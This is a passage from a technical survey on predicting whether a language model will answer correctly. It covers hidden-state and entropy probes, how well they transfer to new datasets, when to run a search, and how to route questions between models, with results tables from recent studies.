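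The table shows the average AUROC for four of these signals. The figures for the training dataset are averages over five models, while the transfer figures are for Qwen3 8B.

| Signal | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
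| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio measures how much attention goes to the prompt compared with the answer written so far. It transferred almost perfectly between datasets with the same format but hardly at all between formats, plausibly because it depends on the length and layout of the prompt and answer, which change with the format. If researchers had tested only on new short-answer datasets, the ratio would have appeared to generalize better than any other signal.

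Internal variance was weaker at first but barely declined. It consists of three numbers: how much the hidden states differ in direction from layer to layer, how widely they spread, and the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. A probe with only three inputs can learn little about topics or formats, which may be why it transferred so well.

Probes with few inputs can also transfer badly. Those that used only the entropy had an AUROC of 0.421 on new formats, worse than guessing. A probe with one input learns little more than whether high values go with right or wrong answers, so if that relation reverses on the new task, the probe ranks the questions backwards. Srey and colleagues found such reversals with single measures of how hidden states vary across layers. On Gemma 3 12B, hidden states again lost much of their advantage on new formats, but the ranking of the other signals changed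 considerably. More flexible classifiers generally made transfer worse.

Accurate grading matters more when training data come from several datasets. ROUGE-L grades matched a human grader's on 95% of PopQA answers and 85% of TriviaQA answers, but on only 55% of answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. A language-model judge's grades matched the human's on at least 94% of answers in each dataset. If most of the ROUGE-L errors on SciQ were right answers marked wrong, a probe trained on all three datasets could learn to predict that the model will fail science questions it can answer. Probes trained on the judge's grades did best.

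The probes' accuracy also depended on the prompt. On two multiple-choice datasets, the probes were generally least accurate when the prompt asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, even though the models' own accuracy did not fall. Asking for step-by-step reasoning recovered some of the loss. On MATH-500, reasoning greatly improved both Gemma's answers and the probes' predictions. Training data that mixes different kinds of prompts may therefore be harder to learn from than one would expect from the number of datasets.

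### From benchmarks to open-ended facts

Srey and colleagues then pooled about 7,000 graded answers from all seven datasets and trained new probes on them. The models wrote about 500 subjects, including people, artworks, cities and films, and the probes scored each factual claim in these long texts. For comparison, they trained other probes on just 256 claims from one set of biographies. The table shows the average AUROC on eight other sets of texts, with a standard error of about 0.01.

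| Signal | Training data | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | seven benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Last hidden state | biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance | seven benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Internal variance | biography claims | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| Entropy | none | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |

Probes on hidden states did at least as well when trained on a few hundred claims of the right kind as when trained on thousands of answers from varied benchmarks. On Qwen, probes on internal variance did better when trained on the benchmark answers, but the differences on the other two models are too small to matter. The entropy score, which needs no training, matched or beat every probe in the table.

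Other benchmark-trained probes did slightly better than these, but for each model the best of them was within about 0.01 of the best untrained score. The probes need only one answer from the model, so they take less compute than methods that compare several. But training on seven datasets did not produce a detector that was clearly better than the model's own token probabilities.

### Every combination of up to four benchmarks

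In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) ran the most thorough test of which data to include in a training mixture. They took ten mathematics and science benchmarks, trained classifiers on every combination of one to four of them (385 in all), and tested each classifier on the benchmarks left out. They repeated this for nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters.

The classifiers estimate whether an answer is right from the entropy of the model's token probabilities while it writes that answer, not from the question. They summarise this entropy using only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The method then averages the estimates to predict the model's accuracy on a whole benchmark.

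With one training benchmark, the median error was 0.20 to 0.27, depending on the model. An error of 0.20 would mean, for example, predicting 80% accuracy on a benchmark where the model gets 60%. With four training benchmarks, the median error fell to between 0.06 and 0.16, and it depended much less on which benchmarks were used.

The difficulty of the training benchmarks mattered a great deal. Combinations on which the models averaged about 40% to 70% accuracy gave the best estimates, while those with only easy or only hard problems did worse. Pairing very easy problems with very hard ones also seems to help. Training on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, gave lower errors for all nine models than training on a medium-difficulty pair, MATH and SciBench. The choice of training benchmarks could change the median error by 0.10 to 0.15, while the type of classifier and the choice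 of signals changed it by at most about 0.04.

These results concern averages over whole benchmarks. A predictor that gave every question in a benchmark the same score, equal to the model's accuracy on that benchmark, would get a perfect result. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro are therefore measuring something close to base-rate estimation. This is useful for monitoring a system, but it does not show that more varied training data improves predictions for individual questions.

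### Leaving out whole tasks

Leave-one-task-out testing checks whether training on a mixture of tasks has made a predictor more general. It trains the predictor on all the tasks but one, then tests it on the one left out. Splitting each dataset into training and test questions cannot show this, because the predictor has been trained on every task in the test. Repeating the procedure for every task keeps the result from depending on one lucky choice, such as a task that happens to resemble the training data.

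A predictor tested on a benchmark it wasn't trained on may still have been trained on a very similar task. *Entropy Sentinel* uses ten benchmarks, including both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, which consists of variations on GSM8K problems. A predictor trained on one of these has effectively been trained on the other. Adding training benchmarks makes it more likely that one of them is similar to the test benchmark, which may explain some of the improvement from one training benchmark to four.

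*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) calls leaving one dataset out of training a "near" shift and compares it with harder tests. The table gives results on short-answer datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, using probes that read hidden states from a middle layer or the top of the model. The score measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system discards its lowest-confidence answers. It is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

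| Training data | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| All the other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different tasks | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The usual leave-one-out test gives a much more favourable result than removing the whole task. Training on several datasets from other tasks instead of one raised the middle-layer score by only 0.03, and it made the top layer's already weak ranking worse than random.

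Testing a probe on a task left out of its training reveals shortcuts but does not remove them. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) explains this for probes that grade the writing of language learners. Exam boards set different essay topics at different levels, so a probe can learn to grade by topic. Such a probe scores lower on a collection of essays held out of training, but it has still learned the shortcut from the other collections. To reduce the probe's reliance on topic, researchers would have to change the training data or the signals that the probe can use.

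### More tasks or more examples?

Adding more examples of the same kind soon stops helping much. Srey and colleagues found that most of their signals needed only 128 to 256 graded answers to do reasonably well on the training dataset. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, 1,000 examples were almost as good as 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. But samples of every size came from a varied mixture, so this does not mean that 1,000 trivia questions would have been enough.

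Variety within one dataset may matter as much as the number of datasets. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes to judge whether statements were true, not to predict a model's success. Probes trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities. Cencerrado and colleagues similarly found that trivia was better training data than narrower sets of facts.

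Some predictors also transfer without mixed training data. Davidov and colleagues trained a probe on GSM8K that worked almost as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on those problems, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly weaker. Their probe reads hidden states while the model reasons, and both datasets contain mathematics problems.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*) used only English questions from TriviaQA to train models to say whether they knew an answer. They asked this separately from the question itself. Their method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, then moves the weights towards the copies that did best. Before training, the yes-or-no predictions of a Qwen model with three billion parameters matched its results on 62.7% of trivia questions, below the 64.3% that always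 saying "no" would have matched. After training, its predictions matched its results on 69.6% of questions, compared with 51.2% for always saying "yes". They report that the improvement carried over to other datasets and languages, and to invented facts that they had taught the models beforehand.

The calibrator experiment by Kamath and colleagues is the clearest evidence that variety helps when the number of examples stays the same, but the gain was small and the calibrator used answer probabilities. For predictors that see only the question, no study appears to have separated the effect of variety from that of the number of examples. Researchers could train one predictor on 4,000 questions from a single task and others on 4,000 questions divided among two, four and eight tasks, with the model succeeding equally often on each task. Testing all the predictors on the same tasks, none of them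 used in training, would measure the effect of variety alone.

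## Deciding when to look something up

A system that searches for every question runs unnecessary searches and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one from a misleading page. Adaptive retrieval answers from memory when the model is likely to be right and searches otherwise. A correctness predictor seems useful for making that choice, though it estimates only one of the quantities the choice depends on.

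### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that the model is right from memory and q the chance that it is right after a search. If a right answer is worth V more than a wrong one, and a search costs C in money and delay, then searching pays when

V × (q − p) > C

The gain in accuracy, q − p, depends on how often a search corrects an answer that would have been wrong (f) and how often it spoils one that would have been right (b):

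q − p = (1 − p) × f − p × b

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents and a search costs 1 cent. The model has a 10% chance of knowing when a village chess club was founded. Hardly any page mentions the club, so a search would correct only 5% of wrong answers and make 30% of right ones wrong. Searching would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is worth 0.15 cents. The model has a 60% chance of knowing the release year of a well-documented film, and a search would correct 80% of wrong answers and make 5% of right ones wrong. Searching would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.29, which is worth 2.9 cents. The search is therefore worth its cost for the film but not for the club, even though the model is far more likely to know the answer about the film.

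If f and b were the same for every question, only p would matter, and the system should search whenever

p < (f − C/V) / (f + b)

This cut-off works only if the predictor is calibrated. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, divide the same factors into need (whether the model fails unaided), utility (what the search adds) and affordability. They note that need depends only on the model and the task, whereas utility also depends on the search tool. The value of a right answer varies too. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a medical diagnosis can justify a much longer search than casual conversation.

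### Searching for obscure subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured how often search helps and harms. They asked a version of GPT-3 questions from PopQA, a dataset they built, with and without a retrieved Wikipedia passage. GPT-3 was right both ways on 24% of questions and wrong both ways on 49%. Adding the passage changed a wrong answer to a right one on 17% and a right answer to a wrong one on 10%. Always searching therefore raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, while choosing perfectly when to search would have raised it to 51%. The passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it corrected GPT-3, but in only 14% of the cases where it made a right answer wrong.

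These figures give f = 17/66, or 0.26, and b = 10/34, or 0.29. If both rates held for every question and searches were free, the system should search when p is below 0.47. If a search cost 5% of the value of a right answer, the cut-off would fall to 0.38.

Mallen and colleagues' system searched when the subject's Wikipedia page had fewer views than a cut-off, rather than estimating p. They set the cut-off separately for each type of fact, using questions with known answers. Their best system reached 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. It combined search with background passages written by GPT-3 itself, so the gain does not come purely from choosing between memory and search.

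With one search engine, GPT-3 needed to search for only 40% of the questions, and adaptive retrieval cut the cost of using the model by about half. On another dataset, where most subjects are obscure, the saving was only 15%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less because their memory was rarely more reliable than a search.

### Searching for complex questions

A single search may not be enough for a question that combines several facts. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model to read each question and choose between no search, one search and a series of searches. The training label for each question was the simplest strategy that had produced a right answer. The table gives averages over six datasets, with time relative to a single search.

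| Strategy | FLAN-T5 3B accuracy | Time | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 16.0% | 0.11 | 44.3% | 0.71 |
| Search once | 38.9% | 1.00 | 45.3% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 42.1% | 3.60 | 49.0% | 1.46 |
| Search repeatedly | 43.7% | 8.81 | 49.7% | 3.33 |
| Perfect classifier | 49.9% | 2.11 | 58.6% | 1.03 |

Adaptive-RAG took less than half as long as repeated searching and was one or two points less accurate. But its classifier identified only 31% of the questions that needed no search. When every strategy failed on a training question, the researchers labelled it as needing one search if it came from a dataset of simple questions, and several if it came from a dataset of complex ones. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising the style of each dataset. It is an assessor, so its success is little evidence of what the model's hidden states contain.

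Jeong and colleagues also tested Self-RAG, a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to decide when to search. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 31.6%, below the 38.9% that the smaller FLAN-T5 scored with one search per question. The underlying models differ, so the gap may have little to do with search decisions.

### Do uncertainty scores beat simple rules?

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 methods for deciding when to search, using one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one keyword search engine. The comparison uses 500 questions from each of six datasets. These are Natural Questions, SQuAD, TriviaQA, and three whose questions combine several facts (HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA). Most of the methods have the model draft an answer, measure how uncertain the draft is, and search if the uncertainty is high.

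In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) then tried to decide when to look something up without first having the model draft an answer. Their classifiers used features such as page views, how often a name appears in a body of text, and whether the question asks for a count or a comparison. They report that these features work about as well as the uncertainty scores and require much less computation.

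The table shows the published results averaged over the six datasets. The third row is an extra baseline that applies whichever of the first two rules did better on each dataset.

| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 32.8% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always search once | 38.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Better of these two for each dataset | 38.9% | 0.67 | 1.0 |
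| Question type | 38.2% | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| Popularity | 38.5% | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Highest token entropy in a draft | 39.3% | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| SeaKR (internal states) | 37.8% | 1.60 | 13.1 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 40.3% | 1.85 | 3.2 |
| DRAGIN (token probabilities and attention) | 41.1% | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| Search whenever memory is wrong | 47.1% | 0.67 | 1.7 |

The methods that search at most once all score within about a point of the third row, which treats all questions in a dataset the same. With 500 questions per dataset, differences this small could be chance. The third row also has a small unfair advantage because its rule was chosen using the test results. Marina and colleagues' features match the uncertainty scores, but mostly because both lead to searching for nearly every question on some datasets and for few on TriviaQA.

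Counting only searches also overstates the savings from uncertainty scores. Compared with always searching, the entropy method avoided 0.18 searches per question but added 0.8 model calls, because the model first drafts an answer and then writes a second one if it searches. The method is worthwhile only if a search uses more resources than about four model calls. Some other scores compare several sampled drafts, which the published counts seem to treat as one call. A correctness predictor would avoid these extra calls because it needs no draft.

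DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG reached higher accuracy by searching several times for some questions, so accuracy is a poor measure of self-knowledge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured self-knowledge separately, as the AUROC for predicting whether the model is right from memory. DRAGIN's AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58 on every dataset, close to guessing. SeaKR had an AUROC of 0.77 on SQuAD and 0.78 on TriviaQA, but still searched for every question in both datasets.

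The last row of the table shows a system that predicts perfectly which questions the model will get wrong from memory. It searches only for those questions, which are 67% of the total, and accuracy rises by 14 points. Nearly four-fifths of its searches still end in a wrong answer. A system that also predicted which searches would succeed could reach the same accuracy with 0.14 searches per question. On TriviaQA, the published figures imply that searching corrected 10.0% of answers and turned 12.6% from right to wrong. A better search engine would change these numbers, and therefore when the model should search, even if the model could answer no more questions from memory.

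### Triggers on a new dataset

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also set the rule for each uncertainty score on one dataset and applied it to the others. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value, but the systems became worse at predicting whether the model knew the answer and tended to search more often.

Always searching beats never searching on four of the six datasets, so extra searching can hide bad judgements about when to search. TriviaQA is a better test because searching lowers accuracy there. All 27 uncertainty scores lost accuracy when their search rules came from another dataset, with average relative drops of 1.8% to 6.8%. Most of the scores need no training, so it was mainly the cut-off that failed to transfer, as with some of the trivia-trained probes.

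### Reading the need for a search from hidden states

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained linear probes on a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict whether it would fail a task without a tool. Their benchmark has 15 kinds of single-step task, including arithmetic, factual questions and tracing short programs. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

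These scores probably depend heavily on information in the questions themselves. The hard arithmetic tasks have visibly larger numbers, and the hard factual questions concern invented people and events. A probe trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones led to an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 84.8% for the main probe at a similar number of tool calls. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out surface cues.

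They also applied the probe, without retraining, to real questions for Qwen3 4B. This is a direct test of transfer for a correctness predictor.

| Test dataset | Probe trained on the tool benchmark | Probe trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.731 | 0.746 |
| TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.798 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Bamboogle | 0.675 | 0.802 |
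| MuSiQue | 0.695 | 0.640 |

Each AUROC is calculated within a single dataset, so the probe could not have gained by recognising which dataset a question came from. Its transfer is impressive given how artificial the training tasks were. But the probes in the last column were trained on at most 250 questions each, and the gap might be larger with more data. The researchers also did not test a question-only assessor or another model's hidden states, so the shared signal could still be familiarity or general difficulty.

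Their system acts on the prediction by starting the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." On the benchmark, this cut Qwen3 4B's tool calls by 38% and lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to 88.5%. Llama 3.1 8B often did not follow the sentence, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%.

On the real questions, the researchers retrained the probe for each dataset and report up to 56% fewer searches than the model made by default, which was two or three for many questions. A prompt that made searching mandatory already reduced this to little more than one search per question. Compared with this baseline of always searching, the probe saved very little. On 250 questions from TriviaQA, the probe led to 275 searches and 69.2% accuracy, against 289 and 68.8% with the prompt. On HotpotQA, the probe led to more searches than the prompt (404 against 367)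 but higher accuracy (28.8% against 26.0%).

### Agents that decide for themselves

Many current systems let the model choose when to call a search tool, and models differ widely in how often they do. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several agents and found that GPT ran a search for 14% of them and Claude for 83%. These rates alone don't show which agent is better at judging what it knows, because the difference could also come from one agent searching more often for current information or for a source to cite.

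Wu and colleagues compared such decisions with both baselines by asking seven models to describe people, places and other subjects from real chats. The table shows four of the models, with the share of questions searched in brackets.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
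| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

None of the seven models scored higher by deciding for itself when to search than by always searching. For GPT-5.5, searching made almost no difference on average, although the last column suggests it helped with some questions and harmed others. The figures in that column are too high because they use the better of two scores for each question, chosen after the fact. Even two attempts without searching would differ by chance, especially for GPT-5.5, whose answers the researchers sampled at temperature 1.

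Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the open models' hidden states. The classifiers predicted need better than the models' own statements did, and they improved results when the number of searches was limited. Classifiers for utility were unreliable. This is expected under the decision rule, since hidden states from before a search can reflect what the model remembers but not what the search engine will return.

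Some researchers think models recognise their limits but do not act on them. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four models made the wrong decision about whether to search 31% to 42% of the time. They would have been wrong only 26% to 31% of the time if they had never searched. When a probe on the model's hidden states made the decision instead, the error rate on held-out questions fell from 30% to 20% for Qwen3 8B and from 29% to 16% for Llama 3.1 8B.

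The probe therefore found information that the models' decisions did not reflect. Calling this a gap between knowing and doing is a stronger claim, because the researchers trained the probe on the models' failures but did not tell the models to search only when they would otherwise fail. The labels also measure only whether a search was needed, so a needed search counts as the right decision even if it could not have found the answer. The probes did worse on factual questions than on arithmetic, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to difficulty being visible in an arithmetic problem but not in a factual question.

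Another approach is to train the model to decide when to search. *When to Retrieve* (2024) trains a model to output a special marker when it needs a search. *SAAS* (2026) describes several later methods that use reinforcement learning, some of which penalise unnecessary searches or reward the model for relying on memory when it knows enough.

An agent must also decide when to stop searching. The same rule applies after every search, with p now meaning the chance of being right given everything found so far. P(IK) could in principle provide this estimate, since it rises when a relevant article precedes the question, though incorrect material can also raise it. Current agents seem to lack a good estimate of p. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that they usually stop when they hit a fixed limit or have already given an answer, and that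 heavy searching tends to indicate a failing attempt. According to *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rarely stop querying a source even after judging its results useless.

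## Choosing which model should answer

A service with several language models can save money by using the expensive ones only where they help. Routing picks one model for each question before any model answers. A cascade runs a cheap model first, checks its answer, and runs a stronger model if the answer looks doubtful. The cascade can use the cheap model's answer to decide whether the stronger model is needed, but the service then pays for both models on every question that reaches the stronger one. Suppose a cheap answer costs 1 cent, a strong one costs 10 cents, and half the questions need the strong model. A cascade then costs 6 cents per question on average, while a router that sends the same half straight to the strong model costs 5.5 cents.

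Correctness predictors suit routing because they need no answer. The usual rule takes each model's predicted chance of success on question x, pᵢ(x), and its expected cost, cᵢ, and picks the model with the highest value of

pᵢ(x) − λ × cᵢ

where λ sets how much accuracy the system will give up to save one unit of cost. With costs in cents and λ at 0.02, the strong model must be at least 18 percentage points more likely to succeed to justify its extra 9 cents. This is the same trade-off as in deciding whether to search, with a second model in place of the search engine.

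The rule compares probabilities from different predictors, so calibration matters. If one model's predictor is always 10 points too high, the router will send that model too many questions. Predictors often become miscalibrated in this way on unfamiliar tasks.

### What a router needs to know

The invented success rates below illustrate two routing problems. The first is choosing between a small and a large model that differ in strength, and the second is choosing between models A and B, which are equally good overall. Each kind of question makes up a quarter of the total.

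| Questions | Small | Large | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy law | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Easy chemistry | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Hard law | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Hard chemistry | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | 0.625 | 0.885 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A router choosing between the small and large models only needs to recognise hard questions. Sending those to the large model gives an accuracy of 0.875, almost as high as when the large model answers everything.

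Question difficulty doesn't help a router choose between A and B, because both average 0.90 on easy questions and 0.60 on hard ones. A router that also recognises the subject can raise accuracy from 0.75 to 0.875 by sending law questions to A and chemistry questions to B. But an outside observer could learn which model is better at each subject from their past results. A router would need more detailed information to find the hard law questions that A gets wrong and B gets right. This is the only part of the choice where a model's hidden states might provide information that the question does not.

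### Routing mathematics problems with probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route problems among five options: a Qwen mathematics model and a DeepSeek model, each with seven billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings. A separate probe for each option predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be right. The router applied the rule above, with costs based on commercial prices and the average length of each option's answers in training.

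The table shows accuracy, with the cost of running the whole test set in brackets. The router row gives a setting that matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort. The last row shows a router given advance information about which options will succeed.

| Choice | MATH | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 82.7% ($3.28) | 10.0% ($0.04) | 94.5% ($0.43) |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 91.4% ($18.43) | 56.7% ($0.43) | 88.4% ($1.39) |
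| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 86.6% ($4.00) | 40.0% ($0.07) | 90.0% ($0.39) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4% ($11.78) | 83.3% ($0.49) | 93.3% ($0.82) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0% ($40.00) | 93.3% ($1.74) | 94.4% ($2.14) |
| Probe router | 92.1% ($12.56) | 93.3% ($1.13) | 94.5% ($0.47) |
| Perfect router | 95.7% ($6.44) | 93.3% ($0.55) | 97.8% ($0.42) |

The paper's headline result is that the router matched the high setting's accuracy on MATH at about 70% lower cost. Using the medium setting for every problem also saves about 70% and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router was 0.7 points more accurate than always using medium and cost 7% more. Configured differently, it was 0.3 points more accurate than always using medium and cost 12% less.

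The probes were still useful. Randomly assigning MATH problems to the options, in the same proportions as the router, would have given an accuracy of about 87%. When set to ignore cost, the router reached 93.1%, about a percentage point above the best single option. If the high setting was the best choice at every level of difficulty, recognising hard problems would not be enough to achieve this. The router must have found some problems that suited the other options better, though it may have done so by recognising their type.

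The AIME result is much weaker evidence. The router kept 16 of the 30 problems on the high setting and solved 28 at about 35% lower cost (the paper says 37%). If the high setting solved every problem that the medium one did, only three problems needed the high setting. A router that sent 14 random problems to the medium setting would keep all three on the high setting about one time in seven. The researchers also tried many values of λ on the same problems.

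On GSM8K, the best fixed choice, using the Qwen model alone, was as accurate as the router and slightly cheaper. According to the paper, the router identified this model as the best value, but at the setting in the table it sent 47% of the problems to it and 49% to GPT-OSS-20B at low effort.

Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between their router and a perfect one mainly to unreliable predictions rather than the routing rule. That fits the results, since the perfect router uses the same rule but with the true outcomes instead of the probes' estimates. But some of the gap is unavoidable because chance affects which sampled answers are right.

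These experiments provide little evidence about transfer, because all the probes were trained on mathematics and used to route mathematics problems. The MATH router used probes trained on other MATH problems. The paper also lists separate probes for GSM8K and AIME, with the AIME probes trained on earlier years of the competition. However, a caption describes the router as adapting "without retraining", so it is unclear which probes routed those two test sets.

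The researchers also tested what they call a cascade, which uses the stronger model when the weaker model's probe score falls below a cut-off. It decides before the weaker model answers, so it is a router with two options. A cascade between the Qwen model and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B alone at that setting and cost 17% less.

### How many questions can a system accept?

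Some systems have no stronger model to fall back on, or must pass doubtful questions to a person. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a language model and its predictor together by the share of questions the pair can accept while keeping the error rate on those questions below 5%, 10% or 20%. It finds this share by lowering the cut-off on the predictor's score as far as the error limit allows and counting the questions above it.

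Judging models by their predictors alone would reward a model that always fails, since its results are perfectly predictable. Judging them by accuracy alone can also mislead, because a more accurate model can be less useful if its predictor doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose at most 10% of the answers a system accepts can be wrong. One model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but its predictor gives them all the same score, so the system can accept none of its answers. Another model answers only 60 correctly, but just five of its 55 highest-scored answers are wrong, so the system can accept all 55.

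Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 assessors, which predicted from the question text alone whether the model would answer correctly. They trained the assessors on MMLU-Pro exam questions. On new questions from the same dataset, most assessors had AUROCs close to 0.5, which is chance level, and a few came near 0.7. The best model-assessor pairs could accept a good share of the questions with a 20% error limit, but far fewer with a 10% limit. With limits below 5%, every pair accepted almost none.

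The researchers also looked at the extreme mistakes of the best pair at the 20% limit, which used GPT-4o. The questions that the assessor wrongly predicted GPT-4o would answer correctly were short and often looked simple. Those it wrongly predicted GPT-4o would fail were very long, and many concerned law or engineering. The assessor had probably learned from length and subject.

On BBH, which was absent from the assessors' training data, the pairs could accept fewer questions, and calibration worsened most. The best pairs were also different, partly because the GPT-4o models had no BBH results. The scores on both datasets are optimistic because the method sets the cut-off using the test answers, whereas a real system has to set it in advance.

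### Learned routers against simple rules

A router should at least do better than sending every question to the best single model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that several do not. With 13 leading models, the best routers beat GPT-5, the strongest model in the pool, by up to a relative 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. But the commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5, even though it could choose GPT-5.

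Li and colleagues also tested routing among 20 small models of similar size, which is closer to the choice between models A and B. One of the best methods sorts questions into 64 clusters by meaning and uses each cluster's past results to choose a model. It did about as well as routers that train neural networks. The leading routers also performed similarly to a rule that uses the best model for each dataset, so the researchers suggest that much of the gain comes from telling apart broad domains, such as mathematics and code.

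The routers did badly on questions that three or fewer of the 20 models answered correctly. Two of the best routers picked a model that answered correctly on only 23% and 25% of these questions. Random picks would succeed at most 15% of the time, so the routers' choices still reflected some information about the models' individual strengths.

Nearest-neighbour lookup, an even simpler method, finds the training questions most similar to the new one and averages each model's results on them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with 20 other routers on five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau*. Its average accuracy was 76.95%, against 77.01% for the best router. The best configurations were still 11 to 29 points below a perfect router.

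On the researchers' own benchmark of nine models, questions that at most three models got right made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of this shortfall. On these questions, the routers chose models in nearly the same proportions as on the rest, favouring those with the highest overall accuracy. Lucky answers do not explain much of the shortfall, since about 93% of it remained when the researchers graded each model on a majority of ten answers instead of one.

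Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger text encoder and fine-tuned it for routing. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points, to 69.38%. Nearest-neighbour lookup reached the same accuracy with the extra data and larger encoder but no fine-tuning. The researchers suggest also giving routers evidence from the start of a model's attempt, so that they don't rely on the question alone.

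### Routing in new domains

In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Yang Li (2025) trained routers on one dataset and tested them on others. Their scores, measured across the full range of trade-offs between cost and accuracy, fell by 2.6 points for nearest-neighbour lookup and by up to 6.7 for learned routers. Li argues that lookup adapts better because it uses the most relevant examples. But a linear router scored slightly higher than lookup on the original dataset and almost as high on the new ones (73.7 against 73.9).

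A router can also do well on a new dataset without predicting success on individual questions. If none of the training questions resembles a new question, averaging each model's results on 100 of them gives roughly that model's overall success rate. The router will then choose a model that is good value in general, which may well be good value on the new dataset too.

Choosing a model is harder when a whole domain is held out of training. *SeLMRoute* (2026) tested this with mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotion-related tasks, training on four domains and testing on the fifth. The best average accuracy was 67.3%. In a milder test that held out single datasets, accuracy was lower than on familiar data for every way of representing the questions.

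Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, tested a correctness predictor more directly. They trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to decide which questions to pass to GPT-5. The table shows the probe's AUROC for predicting Llama's success as they trained it on more kinds of data, drawn from Alpaca (general instructions), Big-Math (mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions).

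| Test set | Alpaca only | Alpaca and Big-Math | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (general instructions) | 0.728 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Big-Math | 0.492 | 0.665 | 0.662 |
| MATH | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.739 |
| MMLU | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.679 |
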